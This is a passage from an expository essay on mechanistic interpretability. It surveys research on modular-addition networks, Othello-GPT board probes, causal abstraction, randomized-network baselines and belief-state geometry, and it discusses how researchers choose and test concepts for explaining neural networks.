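Reading the weights directly reveals none of this. The embedding of the number 5 is a list of 128 decimals in no evident order. *Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024) describes two rearrangements that reveal some order. One is to plot the value at a single position in the lists for all 113 numbers, which gives a wavy line. The other is to record one unit's activation on all 12,769 sums and arrange the results in a square, with *a* along one side and *b* along the other, which gives a regular, repeating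 pattern. Tutte had found the first wheel of the Lorenz machine in much the same way.

Tom Lieberum, one of Nanda's co-authors, noticed the repetition early in the project. In a later talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda said the next step was simply to apply a Fourier transform, because the patterns looked periodic, and see what happened. The result was informative because the embedding needed so few waves. A good fit alone would have proved nothing, since the transform can break any list of numbers into waves, just as enough epicycles can follow any repeating path. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had any real strength in the embedding, and the rest of the network used five of those. Before training, the embedding was not concentrated in a few frequencies.

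Nanda took longer to work out what the network did with the waves. He told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he stared at the weights for a week and a half before he understood, and spent another week or two refining the explanation. By then the algorithm seemed natural to him, but he said it had been "emphatically not obvious in foresight".

### Deleting frequencies

Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by altering the network, mostly with ablations, the machine-learning equivalent of lesions. They measured the damage by the loss, the number that training reduces. A network that assigned equal probability to all 113 answers would have a loss of about 4.7.

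| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the activations of 433 units with formulas that use one frequency each | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the parts of the scores that belong to the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the sines and cosines of the five frequencies from what the units pass on | 5.27 |

Deleting the five important frequencies made the network perform worse than guessing, while deleting the other 95% improved it, presumably because they contained only noise and leftovers from memorising. This is much better evidence than Jonas and Kording got from their lesions to the microprocessor, because the explanation implied beforehand which deletions should ruin performance and which should be harmless.

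The explanation also accounted for the late jump. Nanda and colleagues could now test how well the network performed at each stage of training with only the five frequencies, and without them. For the first 1,400 rounds, the network memorised answers and did not use the frequencies. Over the next 8,000 rounds, the clock method steadily took over, though accuracy on unseen sums hardly moved, so the change could not be seen from accuracy alone. Accuracy jumped when the training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the method. But even with the right concept, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

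### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues asked whether networks always find this method, which they called the clock. They trained two transformers to add numbers modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed the attention so that it always mixed the two numbers equally and could not help with multiplication. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles and got every sum right.

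The network with fixed attention averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint between 1 and 5 and the midpoint between 2 and 4 both lie towards 3, while the midpoint between 7 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and their midpoints are all on the line from 3 to 9. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues named this method after the slices between the lines.

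The pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. This shows up in the score as an extra factor, which is the distance of the midpoint from the centre:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The network gets round the problem by using several frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

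Zhong and colleagues tested for the extra factor by measuring how much the correct answer's score depends on how far apart a and b are. Under the clock method, it should not depend on that distance. On a scale from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (no dependence), the ordinary network got 0.85 and the one with fixed attention got 0.17. The researchers also compared the effect of nudging a's embedding with the effect of nudging b's, which should match if the network only averages the points. The effects were 99% similar with fixed attention and 33% similar with ordinary attention.

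Checking how well a formula fits is less reliable. When Zhong and colleagues isolated the main circles of the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, but the clock formula still explained 75%. An investigator who had considered only the clock formula might have taken the 75% as rough confirmation. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found the same problem with artificial scores, where the ingredients of either formula explained 81% of the variation in scores produced by the other. This is a mild case of underdetermination, because a better test can distinguish the two formulas.

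Many networks fit neither description. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, only 34% of their one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of their deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others used lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### From clocks to rearrangements

The turns of a clock hand form what mathematicians call a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways of rearranging five books on a shelf form another group. Two turns of a clock hand give the same result in either order, but two rearrangements of the books may not, so a circle cannot represent the rearrangements.

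Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a broader concept, the group representation. It assigns each operation a matrix, so that performing two operations in turn corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For example, turning a clock hand corresponds to multiplying by a two-by-two matrix. Under this proposal, a network trained on rearrangements would multiply larger matrices and check each possible answer by undoing it, as the clock network does when it turns back by c.

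In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) analyzed networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They found that the networks relied on cosets, which are sets such as "all the rearrangements that move the first book to fourth place". Suppose there are five books, and one rearrangement moves the first book to fourth place, then another moves whatever is in fourth place to second. Together they move the first book to second place, which leaves 24 of the 120 possible answers. Following the other books in the same way leaves only one.

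It is hard to choose between these explanations by searching a network for matrices, because the search would succeed even if the network never multiplied any. A unit that responds only to such a coset produces a pattern that can be built exactly from the entries of the group's matrices. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried to reconcile the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). They found that the units' weights involve small sets of vectors that the group's matrices only shuffle among themselves. This explanation uses both concepts, since the vectors belong to a representation and the shuffling corresponds to cosets.

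### One method or several?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that all these networks follow one general method. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to reconstruct a number from its remainders. If an hour on an ordinary clock leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4, it must be 5 o'clock. Each remainder picks out a set of evenly spaced hours, called a coset, and 5 is the only hour in both.

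That exact method can't work for 113 because 113 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset, a set of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a particular frequency. In the seven-hour table, for example, the answers 1, 2 and 3 have positive scores when k = 1. When k = 2, the answers 2, 5 and 6 do, so only 2 is in both sets.

They also prove how many frequencies such a method needs. By their formula, on a clock with 113 hours, six random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the correct score will beat every other score by more than a tenth of the maximum. With ten times as many hours, eight are enough. When they trained networks on clocks of many sizes, the number of frequencies grew just as slowly for both the clock and the pizza designs.

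The proofs assume that each unit follows a wave of a single frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how units reach that state. Each begins with a random mixture of frequencies, and the starting weights determine which one eventually dominates.

It is possible to see the clock and the pizza come out of the same kind of layer. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) considers units that each calculate

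max(0, cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂))

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the unit's own starting angles. The unit passes the result to answer c with the weight cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂). No unit multiplies a quantity based on a by one based on b. Yet with random starting angles, the chance of a correct answer approaches certainty as the number of units grows. The average contribution of a unit works out at about 0.14 × cos(w(a + b − c)), which has the form of the clock's score. If every unit has to use the same starting angle for both numbers, as it must when fixed attention has already averaged them, the same calculation gives

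0.21 × |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

which has the form of the pizza's.

*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* overstates its case in saying that the clock and pizza are not competing interpretations at all. In terms of David Marr's levels of analysis, the two accounts describe the same problem and, on McCracken's view, the same general procedure, but they differ on how the network carries it out. Zhong and colleagues found that a pizza network is less confident in its answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite on its circles, which an engineer would need to know to predict which sums were most likely to fail. It is also unclear where the networks without circles belong.

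Researchers have since found that other kinds of networks also turn numbers into angles. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports this in a network that reads its input one step at a time. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same products of sines and cosines in an image generator that receives pictures of two numbers and draws their sum. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* reports that Llama, a large language model, uses circles that represent remainders, such as those modulo 2 and 5, to help it add.

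### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

If several explanations seem plausible, researchers need a way to grade them. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest using each explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes writing a program that takes the network's weights, uses the explanation to reduce computation, and returns this guaranteed minimum. An explanation is better if the guarantee is closer to the true accuracy and the program needs less computation.

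An investigator who doesn't understand how the network works can still test it on every sum. For the network that adds on a 113-hour clock, there are 12,769 sums with 113 scores each, or 1,442,897 scores to calculate. The result is exact, but this is the longest proof available.

The seven-hour clock shows how an explanation shortens the work. There are 49 sums with seven possible answers each, which makes 343 scores. In the clock formula, a score depends only on a + b − c, so there are just seven totals to calculate, and the correct answer beats every wrong answer by at least 1.60. If the investigator can also show that every real score is within 0.7 of the formula's, then the correct answer scores at least 1.3 and every wrong answer at most 1.1, so the network must always be right. If she can only show that the scores are within 0.9, the correct answer might score 1.1 and a wrong one 1.3,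 so the proof fails even if the network never makes a mistake.

She therefore has to prove a limit on the difference without checking every score, which requires knowing how the units produce the scores. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the original account was incomplete here. Nanda and colleagues had shown that the layer of 512 units produced the right waves, but not how it did so. Zhong and colleagues had described the layer in their pizza network by running every input through it, which gives a description no shorter than a full list of the layer's inputs and outputs.

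The paper's own explanation is that the layer performs numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin strips. Each unit has a different starting angle and supplies one strip. Using this idea, the paper obtains useful guarantees in a number of steps proportional to the number of weights. Running a network once uses most of its weights, so this takes about as much computation as some fixed number of runs. By comparison, testing every input takes 12,769 runs on a 113-hour clock, and four times as many if the number of hours doubles.

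Gross and colleagues tried their method on small transformers that pick out the largest of several numbers. The more they used their understanding of the network, the less computation the proofs took. But a proof must assume the worst about every small error the explanation leaves out, and these errors add up until the guarantee is too weak to be useful. A weak guarantee may therefore mean the explanation is wrong, or only that it is slightly incomplete.

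Proof length is still a better measure of understanding than an investigator's feeling of insight or the share of variation a formula explains. A proof can be short only if the explanation covers many cases at once, as Kepler's laws do and a stenographer's shorthand doesn't. But nobody has to follow the proof, so people who think understanding has to be in somebody's head will not accept proof length as a definition. Measuring proof length also does little to help researchers find an explanation. Gross and colleagues say that their proofs led to no fundamentally new insights about the network.

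### Had people already done the mathematics?

A sceptic could say that Nanda and colleagues found the right concept because they chose a problem that mathematicians had solved long ago. A LessWrong post, *short remark on the subjective mathematical naturalness*, makes a version of this argument. The network receives the number a as a row of zeros with a single 1 in position a. Adding b slides the 1 along by b places, wrapping around to the start when it reaches the end. Fourier waves are the natural way to describe sliding. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a short proof that a slide only multiplies each wave by a fixed number, so addition turns into multiplication. On this view, it would have been surprising if the network had used anything else.

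One reader answered that this came nine and a half months after the discovery, and that predicting the algorithm would have been far more impressive. A researcher at DeepMind apparently did predict it. Nanda told AXRP that the researcher had come up with it independently, and another reader recalled that the person had started by asking how to solve the problem as a transformer. This is close to Benson-Tilsen's advice to his investigator to work on the problem and not on the recordings. It also shows that people who knew the mathematics could find the concept, so the case is weak evidence about what happens when nobody has it.

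The history of the pizza method is a better answer to the sceptic. Measurements that the clock method could not explain led Zhong and colleagues to it, and nobody had described it before. The new concept was close to ones they already had and built on them, since they knew about circles and waves, much as Tutte knew about wheels and periods.

The Fourier transform may also have been less essential than it looks. Most of the 512 units each respond mainly to one frequency, so an investigator who had never heard of the transform could have found the five frequencies by counting the stripes in the units' activations. She would still have had to guess that the waves stood for angles and that the network was adding them, but most of that idea is familiar to anyone who can tell the time.

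Other modular calculations would be a harder test. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) studied networks trained on modular polynomials as well as on addition, subtraction and multiplication. Some of these operations have no known convenient formula, which the paper says would make an exact analysis of the networks difficult. It instead offers two statistics that measure how strongly a few frequencies dominate the weights and how this changes as a network learns. These statistics show that an orderly structure is forming, but not what the network calculates.

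## Looking for a chosen concept inside a network: Othello-GPT and random networks

Regular stripes in the activations of the modular-addition network gave researchers a reason to look for waves. Most networks have no such visible clue, so researchers usually choose a concept first and then check whether the network contains it. They can miss something important if they choose a slightly wrong concept and search for it too strictly. But if the search is flexible enough, they can find almost anything, even in a network that has learned nothing.

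### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so working out the current colour of each disc from a list of moves requires replaying the game.

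In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, which they called Othello-GPT, on such lists. Its only task was to predict the next move. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the symbols showed that C4 is next to B4, or that there was a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a new network trained without any games that opened with C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

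To find out whether the network kept track of the board, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe scores each option by a weighted sum of the activations and picks the option with the highest score. A non-linear probe has an extra layer of units before the final sums, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways. The table shows each probe's lowest error rate across the network's layers.

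| Probe for black, white or empty | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on the untrained one, while the non-linear probe did much better. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in a form that seemed "nonlinear in an essential way".

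A successful probe shows that the network's activations contain information about the board, but the network might not use it. To test this, the researchers adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted one error for each legal move missing from the predictions and one for each illegal move among them. Over 1,000 positions, the adjustment reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

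### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained network and changed only the labels. Their linear probe classified each disc as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours"), and was right on up to 99.6% of squares. In their tests, a linear probe for black and white reached 75.0%, and a non-linear one reached 98.7%.

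The two sets of labels carry the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but it takes more than a weighted sum to get from one to the other:

| Current player | Disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Yours | White |
| White | Mine | White |
| White | Yours | Black |

This is the same kind of pattern as the half adder's XOR gate. No weighted sum of "whose turn" and "whose disc" gets all four rows right, although an extra layer of units can do it easily. The score of 75% also makes sense. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and merely guessed the colour of the rest would be right about three-quarters of the time. (The two papers disagree about untrained networks. Li's linear probe was right on about 73% of their squares, while Nanda and colleagues report about 35%, which is worse than always answering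 "empty".)

The new labels also made the network easier to control. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, the researchers added the probe's "mine" direction to the activations in each layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 that the older, more laborious method achieved in the same test. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. Some of the network's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. This supports the new labels independently of the probes.

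Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and give an example from physics. Suppose a network calculates the gravitational force between two bodies, and one of its units holds the square of the distance between them. An investigator looking for the distance would call this a non-linear code, while one who remembers that Newton's formula divides by r² would call it a simple record of that quantity.

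More games or more complete recordings would not have made the linear probe for black and white work. Li and colleagues still found the board using this less suitable concept and a more flexible probe, and were wrong only about how complicated the network's code had to be. This modestly supports the claim that the right concept is required in practice.

Even the better concept doesn't explain everything the network does. In the second half of a game, the network often computes the legal moves before the layer where the whole board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it uses simpler shortcuts when few squares are empty. Changing the network's internal board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it probably uses both the board and the shortcuts. The general result doesn't seem limited to one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model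 Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar board features.

### One gate with two names

Nanda's labels were better than Li's because the network's own calculations favoured them. For a single logic gate, there may be nothing inside the device to favour one set of labels over another. Suppose an investigator measures a gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high:

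| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If low means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The third column describes an AND gate and the fourth an OR gate. Both descriptions are correct, and measuring the voltages more precisely wouldn't help her choose. If she swaps the labels throughout a half adder, it becomes a device that adds its two inputs plus one, so 0 + 0 gives 1 and 1 + 1 gives 3. She would have to look at what the device is connected to, such as a keyboard or a display, to say which sum it performs.

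This ambiguity is mild, because anyone who knows one description can easily translate it into the other. Putnam saw a much worse one. He had proposed the early account of implementation that a rock warming in the sun satisfies too easily, and in 1988 he turned this problem into a general argument that almost any object implements almost any computation. Suppose someone wants to show that a rock runs a program that goes through the states A, B, A, B. Outside influences keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Call its states at four successive moments s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄, and define A as "s₁ or s₃" and B as "s₂ or s₄". The rock has then gone through A, B, A, B, and the same method works for longer programs. But the person must already know the program's steps to write the definitions, so nobody could learn anything about the program from the rock.

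David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a physical system implements a program only if it would also have responded correctly in states that never occurred, and that the program's states need internal structure. He described a computation's state as a list of components, each of which must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. A program with 20 two-valued components has over a million possible states, and a rock would need 20 parts that responded correctly in every one of them. This requirement rules out ordinary rocks, but a trained neural network has thousands of parts that affect each other.

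### Swapping the insides of two runs

Researchers have turned Chalmers's requirement into a test for neural networks. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a mapping from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables that stays correct under interventions. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching change in the algorithm:

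translate(run(changed network)) = run(changed algorithm)

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Participants see two pairs of objects and have to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. One natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, first for one pair and then for the other, and compares the two answers.

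The usual test is an interchange intervention, which transplants an internal state from one run of the network into another. Suppose the researchers think that certain activations record whether the first pair matches. They run the network on one input, copy those activations, and insert them while it processes a second input:

| Run | First pair | Second pair | Are the pairs alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
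| Original input | Match | Differ | No |
| Input that supplies the activations | Differ | Match | No |
| Original input with the transplant | Differ | Differ | Yes |

The network should output "no" for either input on its own but "yes" after the transplant. A network that had just blended the two runs would be unlikely to do this. Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and report the share of outputs that match the algorithm's, which is called interchange intervention accuracy.

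They also have to decide where to look. In networks trained on this task, no separate group of units corresponded to the first pair. But rotating the activations, which turns each unit's activation into a weighted sum of several, revealed variables that behaved as the algorithm required. The rotation is a linear mapping, like Nanda's probe, and a program searches for the rotation that makes the transplants work best.

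### Any algorithm in any network

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that limit. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended.
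- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- Some setting of each layer would produce any required output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The first four are plausible for most modern networks, at least approximately. The proof works, roughly, because every layer's activations still identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input and compute what the algorithm would do. After a transplant, the mapping can select activations that make the network give the required answer. This improves on Putnam's trick because it still holds under interventions on separate parts, which meets much of Chalmers's demand.

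The theorem does not cover untrained networks, which fail its last assumption. Sutter and colleagues studied those by experiment, training flexible, reversible mappings on small networks that compared pairs of objects. With a linear mapping, agreement with the algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which a researcher might take as a clue to where the network does the comparison. A non-linear mapping removed that clue because agreement was almost perfect in every layer. On a randomly initialised network, the most complicated mapping reached over 80% agreement.

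The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The candidate algorithm chooses a name based on the order in which the two names appear. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned to do this task. Yet the researchers found mappings with 100% agreement for randomly initialised models of every size. For the largest model, a mapping with eight layers was close to perfect throughout training, although the model only began to get the answers right after about 3,000 steps. A linear mapping came close to perfect only at the end of training, and it improved at roughly the same time as the model's own performance.

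A network with random weights has no procedure for working out who received the mango. But its activations depend on the names and their order, so a flexible mapping can learn the procedure itself. As a sign of this, Sutter and colleagues found poor agreement when they tested a mapping on names that were not in its training data. The theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone can find it. For one algorithm that compares pairs, no mapping they tried got above about 50% agreement, and they think their mappings were too small.

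### Thousands of perfect explanations

Simple mappings can produce these odd results too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided complicated mappings by studying networks small enough for a program to try every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which takes two binary inputs. An engineer can build XOR from simpler gates in many ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

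They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers on their own, and found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159, including some for each algorithm. These totals exclude explanations that differ only in swapping 0 and 1, as the AND and OR descriptions of a gate do.

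This is underdetermination in a system where investigators can see everything. It was worse in larger networks, where the typical number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Preferring simple explanations did not narrow them to one.

The problem may be smaller for networks that do more. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little random noise, so few cases could rule out a wrong explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. The test for circuits is also weak, since a part that can do the job alone may do something else in the full network. Still, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

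Someone who only wants to predict or control the network might not mind having several explanations. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. But two wrong accounts of a network could agree on every test so far and still disagree about the next input, and a person who relied on the one that failed there would predict the network's behavior incorrectly.

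### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found active spots in its brain. It had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of comparisons, and some matched the photographs by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for explaining neural networks have a similar weakness, and recommends trying them on networks with random weights.

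One of its examples is BERT, an early language model. Linear probes trained on each layer could predict whether a film review was favourable much better than guessing. But when the researchers trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of BERT with new random weights, no layer of the real model gave reliably better results than the copies. Each word has its own code even in a random network, so a probe can probably do fairly well by learning which codes belong to words like "wonderful" and "dull". The real model's lead over the copies did tend to be larger in later layers, so training may have added something that the test was too weak to confirm. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, beat the random copies only in the middle layers.

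The calculation behind such a test is simple. If B is the number of random networks and b of them score at least as well as the real one, then

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

estimates how often a random network would do so well. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The non-linear probe on Othello-GPT would be likely to pass, since its error was 1.7% on the trained network and more than 25% on the untrained one. The perfect scores for random Pythia models would fail at once.

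Besides comparing a trained network with one that has random weights, researchers could compare it with a half-trained network, shuffle the labels the probe learns, or give new random weights to one block of layers at a time. These comparisons test different things, but none can show which of the XOR network's thousands of explanations is right, because those explanations all fit a network that does compute XOR.

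### Limits on the mapping

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear mappings. This limit is reasonable because every unit in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can easily use anything a weighted sum can recover. In Sutter's experiments, the linear mapping also followed the network's real abilities most closely. However, it sometimes scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that even a linear mapping can learn some of the task.

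Some networks use non-linear codes, which a method that allows only linear mappings could miss. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* mentions small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, which store a symbol's identity as a direction and its place in the sequence as a size. A linear method could also have missed the board in Othello-GPT if researchers had looked only for black and white. The stricter the limit on the mapping, the more the result depends on having the right concept. With no limit, any concept can be found, so finding one is no evidence that the network uses it.

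Another remedy is to test the explanation on new cases. A child who compares pairs of shapes and faces using the general algorithm should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. The earlier mapping failed this kind of test when it was applied to unfamiliar names. In one study of language models, researchers used linear mappings to find the variables a model relied on to decide whether a price lay between two others. Those variables then helped predict whether the model would answer correctly when the question was changed, for example by replacing Canadian dollars with Turkish lira.

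The same paper therefore accepts that a network implements all the algorithms covered by Sutter's theorem, but not that all of them explain what the network does. This seems sensible, but it makes explanation depend on which new cases people care about, and a mapping that works for names and currencies could fail on a case nobody thought to try.

### What a network contains and what it uses

Li and Nanda both checked whether changing the network's internal representation of the board changed its moves. Without that check, they might have been wrong to conclude that the network used the representation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes smaller versions of Othello-GPT, including one with a single layer. A linear probe could read the board from that layer about as well as from the first layer of the larger networks, but editing the representation showed that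 the single-layer network didn't use it to choose moves. A four-layer version did use it.

This distinction is one of several principles that Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw from the history of neuroscience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They number the principles from 0 because the first affects all the others. The table shows how they apply to Othello-GPT.

| Principle | Question | Othello-GPT |
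|---|---|---|
| 0 | How far does the result depend on the method? | A linear probe fails for black and white but works for mine and yours |
| 1 | Is this the right kind of thing to study? | The board shows up as directions that combine many units |
| 2 | Does the network use the information? | Editing the board changes the predicted moves |
| 3 | What exactly does it do? | The new predictions match the moves the rules would allow |
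| 4 | How do the parts depend on each other? | Partly unknown, since legal moves sometimes appear before the full board |
| 5 | What stays the same in other networks? | Seven other models learned similar board features |

An intervention alone cannot answer the third question. For example, when researchers briefly silence a region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song is badly disrupted, but when they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. Silencing the region suddenly disturbs downstream circuits, so the result is misleading about what the region itself does. Language models can also compensate for a missing part, and by different amounts on different inputs.

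For the fourth question, Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember which way to move. Silencing one side of a motor region disturbed its activity only briefly, but when researchers silenced both sides, the activity did not recover in time for the movement. Together, the two results suggest that each side could restore the other, which neither intervention would have shown alone.

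These principles are advice based on past mistakes, and nobody has yet compared researchers who follow them with researchers who don't. They also help more with checking a concept than with finding one. Following them would not have led Li and colleagues to try "mine" and "yours", though Principle 0 might have made them more cautious about calling the code non-linear.

### Predicting the shape before looking

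A more demanding approach is to work out what the network's activations should look like before examining them, as theorists did for the fly's compass. Adam Shai and colleagues took this approach in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained transformers on symbols from simple machines with hidden states. Predicting the next symbol as well as possible requires tracking the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

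Suppose a machine has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step, it prints the letter of its current state with probability 0.8 and each of the other letters with probability 0.1. It then stays in the same state with probability 0.8 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.1. An observer who knows these rules starts with no idea of the state. After each letter, she multiplies the probability of each state by the chance that it would have printed that letter, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and allows for the possible move:

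| Letters so far | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| A, B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| B, A | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

The last two rows differ because the more recent letter counts for more. Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, with a corner for each state. The points for every possible sequence of letters can form an intricate pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The observer can calculate this pattern from the machine's rules without looking at any network.

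Shai and colleagues predicted that a network trained only to guess the next symbol would contain this pattern, and that a linear mapping would be enough to reveal it. They fitted one from the activations to the triangle and found the pattern, which became clearer as training went on. For another machine, the theory implied that some belief states would differ even though they led to the same guess about the next symbol. The last layer has little need to distinguish such states, and the pattern appeared clearly only when the researchers combined the activations of several layers. This second result is stronger evidence than a good fit to the first machine, because a network that tracked only the next guess would not need those distinctions.

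Members of the same group have since found similar structure in recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time. They also used the way attention works to explain why the middle layers of a transformer show a distorted version of the pattern.

A prediction made in advance leaves researchers less room to choose a concept that happens to fit, but other problems remain. In the example, the belief state depends mostly on the last few letters, and even a random network retains some information about those, so a rough version of the triangle is weak evidence without an untrained network for comparison. The researchers also have to show that the network uses the pattern to make its predictions. They could calculate the pattern only because they had designed the machine that printed the symbols, and nobody can write down the hidden states of the process that produces ordinary text.

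## Large language models: which concepts explain them

People who study large language models have to decide which concepts to look for, because nobody can calculate in advance what a network trained on ordinary text should contain. Some think the network's units already match human ideas. Others try to separate the ideas from mixtures of units, borrow concepts from psychology, or invent new words. A few would rather explain how training produced the network than describe the result.

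### Reading single neurons

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads this list and adds something to it. Between the attention operations are blocks of units, which researchers call neurons. In most recent models, a neuron calculates two weighted sums of the list, a "gate" value and an "up" value, and combines them:

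activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones nearly to zero. With a gate of 3, an up value of 2 gives an activation of about 5.7, and an up value of −2 gives about −5.7. With a gate of −3, the same up values give activations of less than 0.3 in size. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers, w, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. A strongly negative activation therefore subtracts w, which may push the model towards quite different words. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and describe each one separately.

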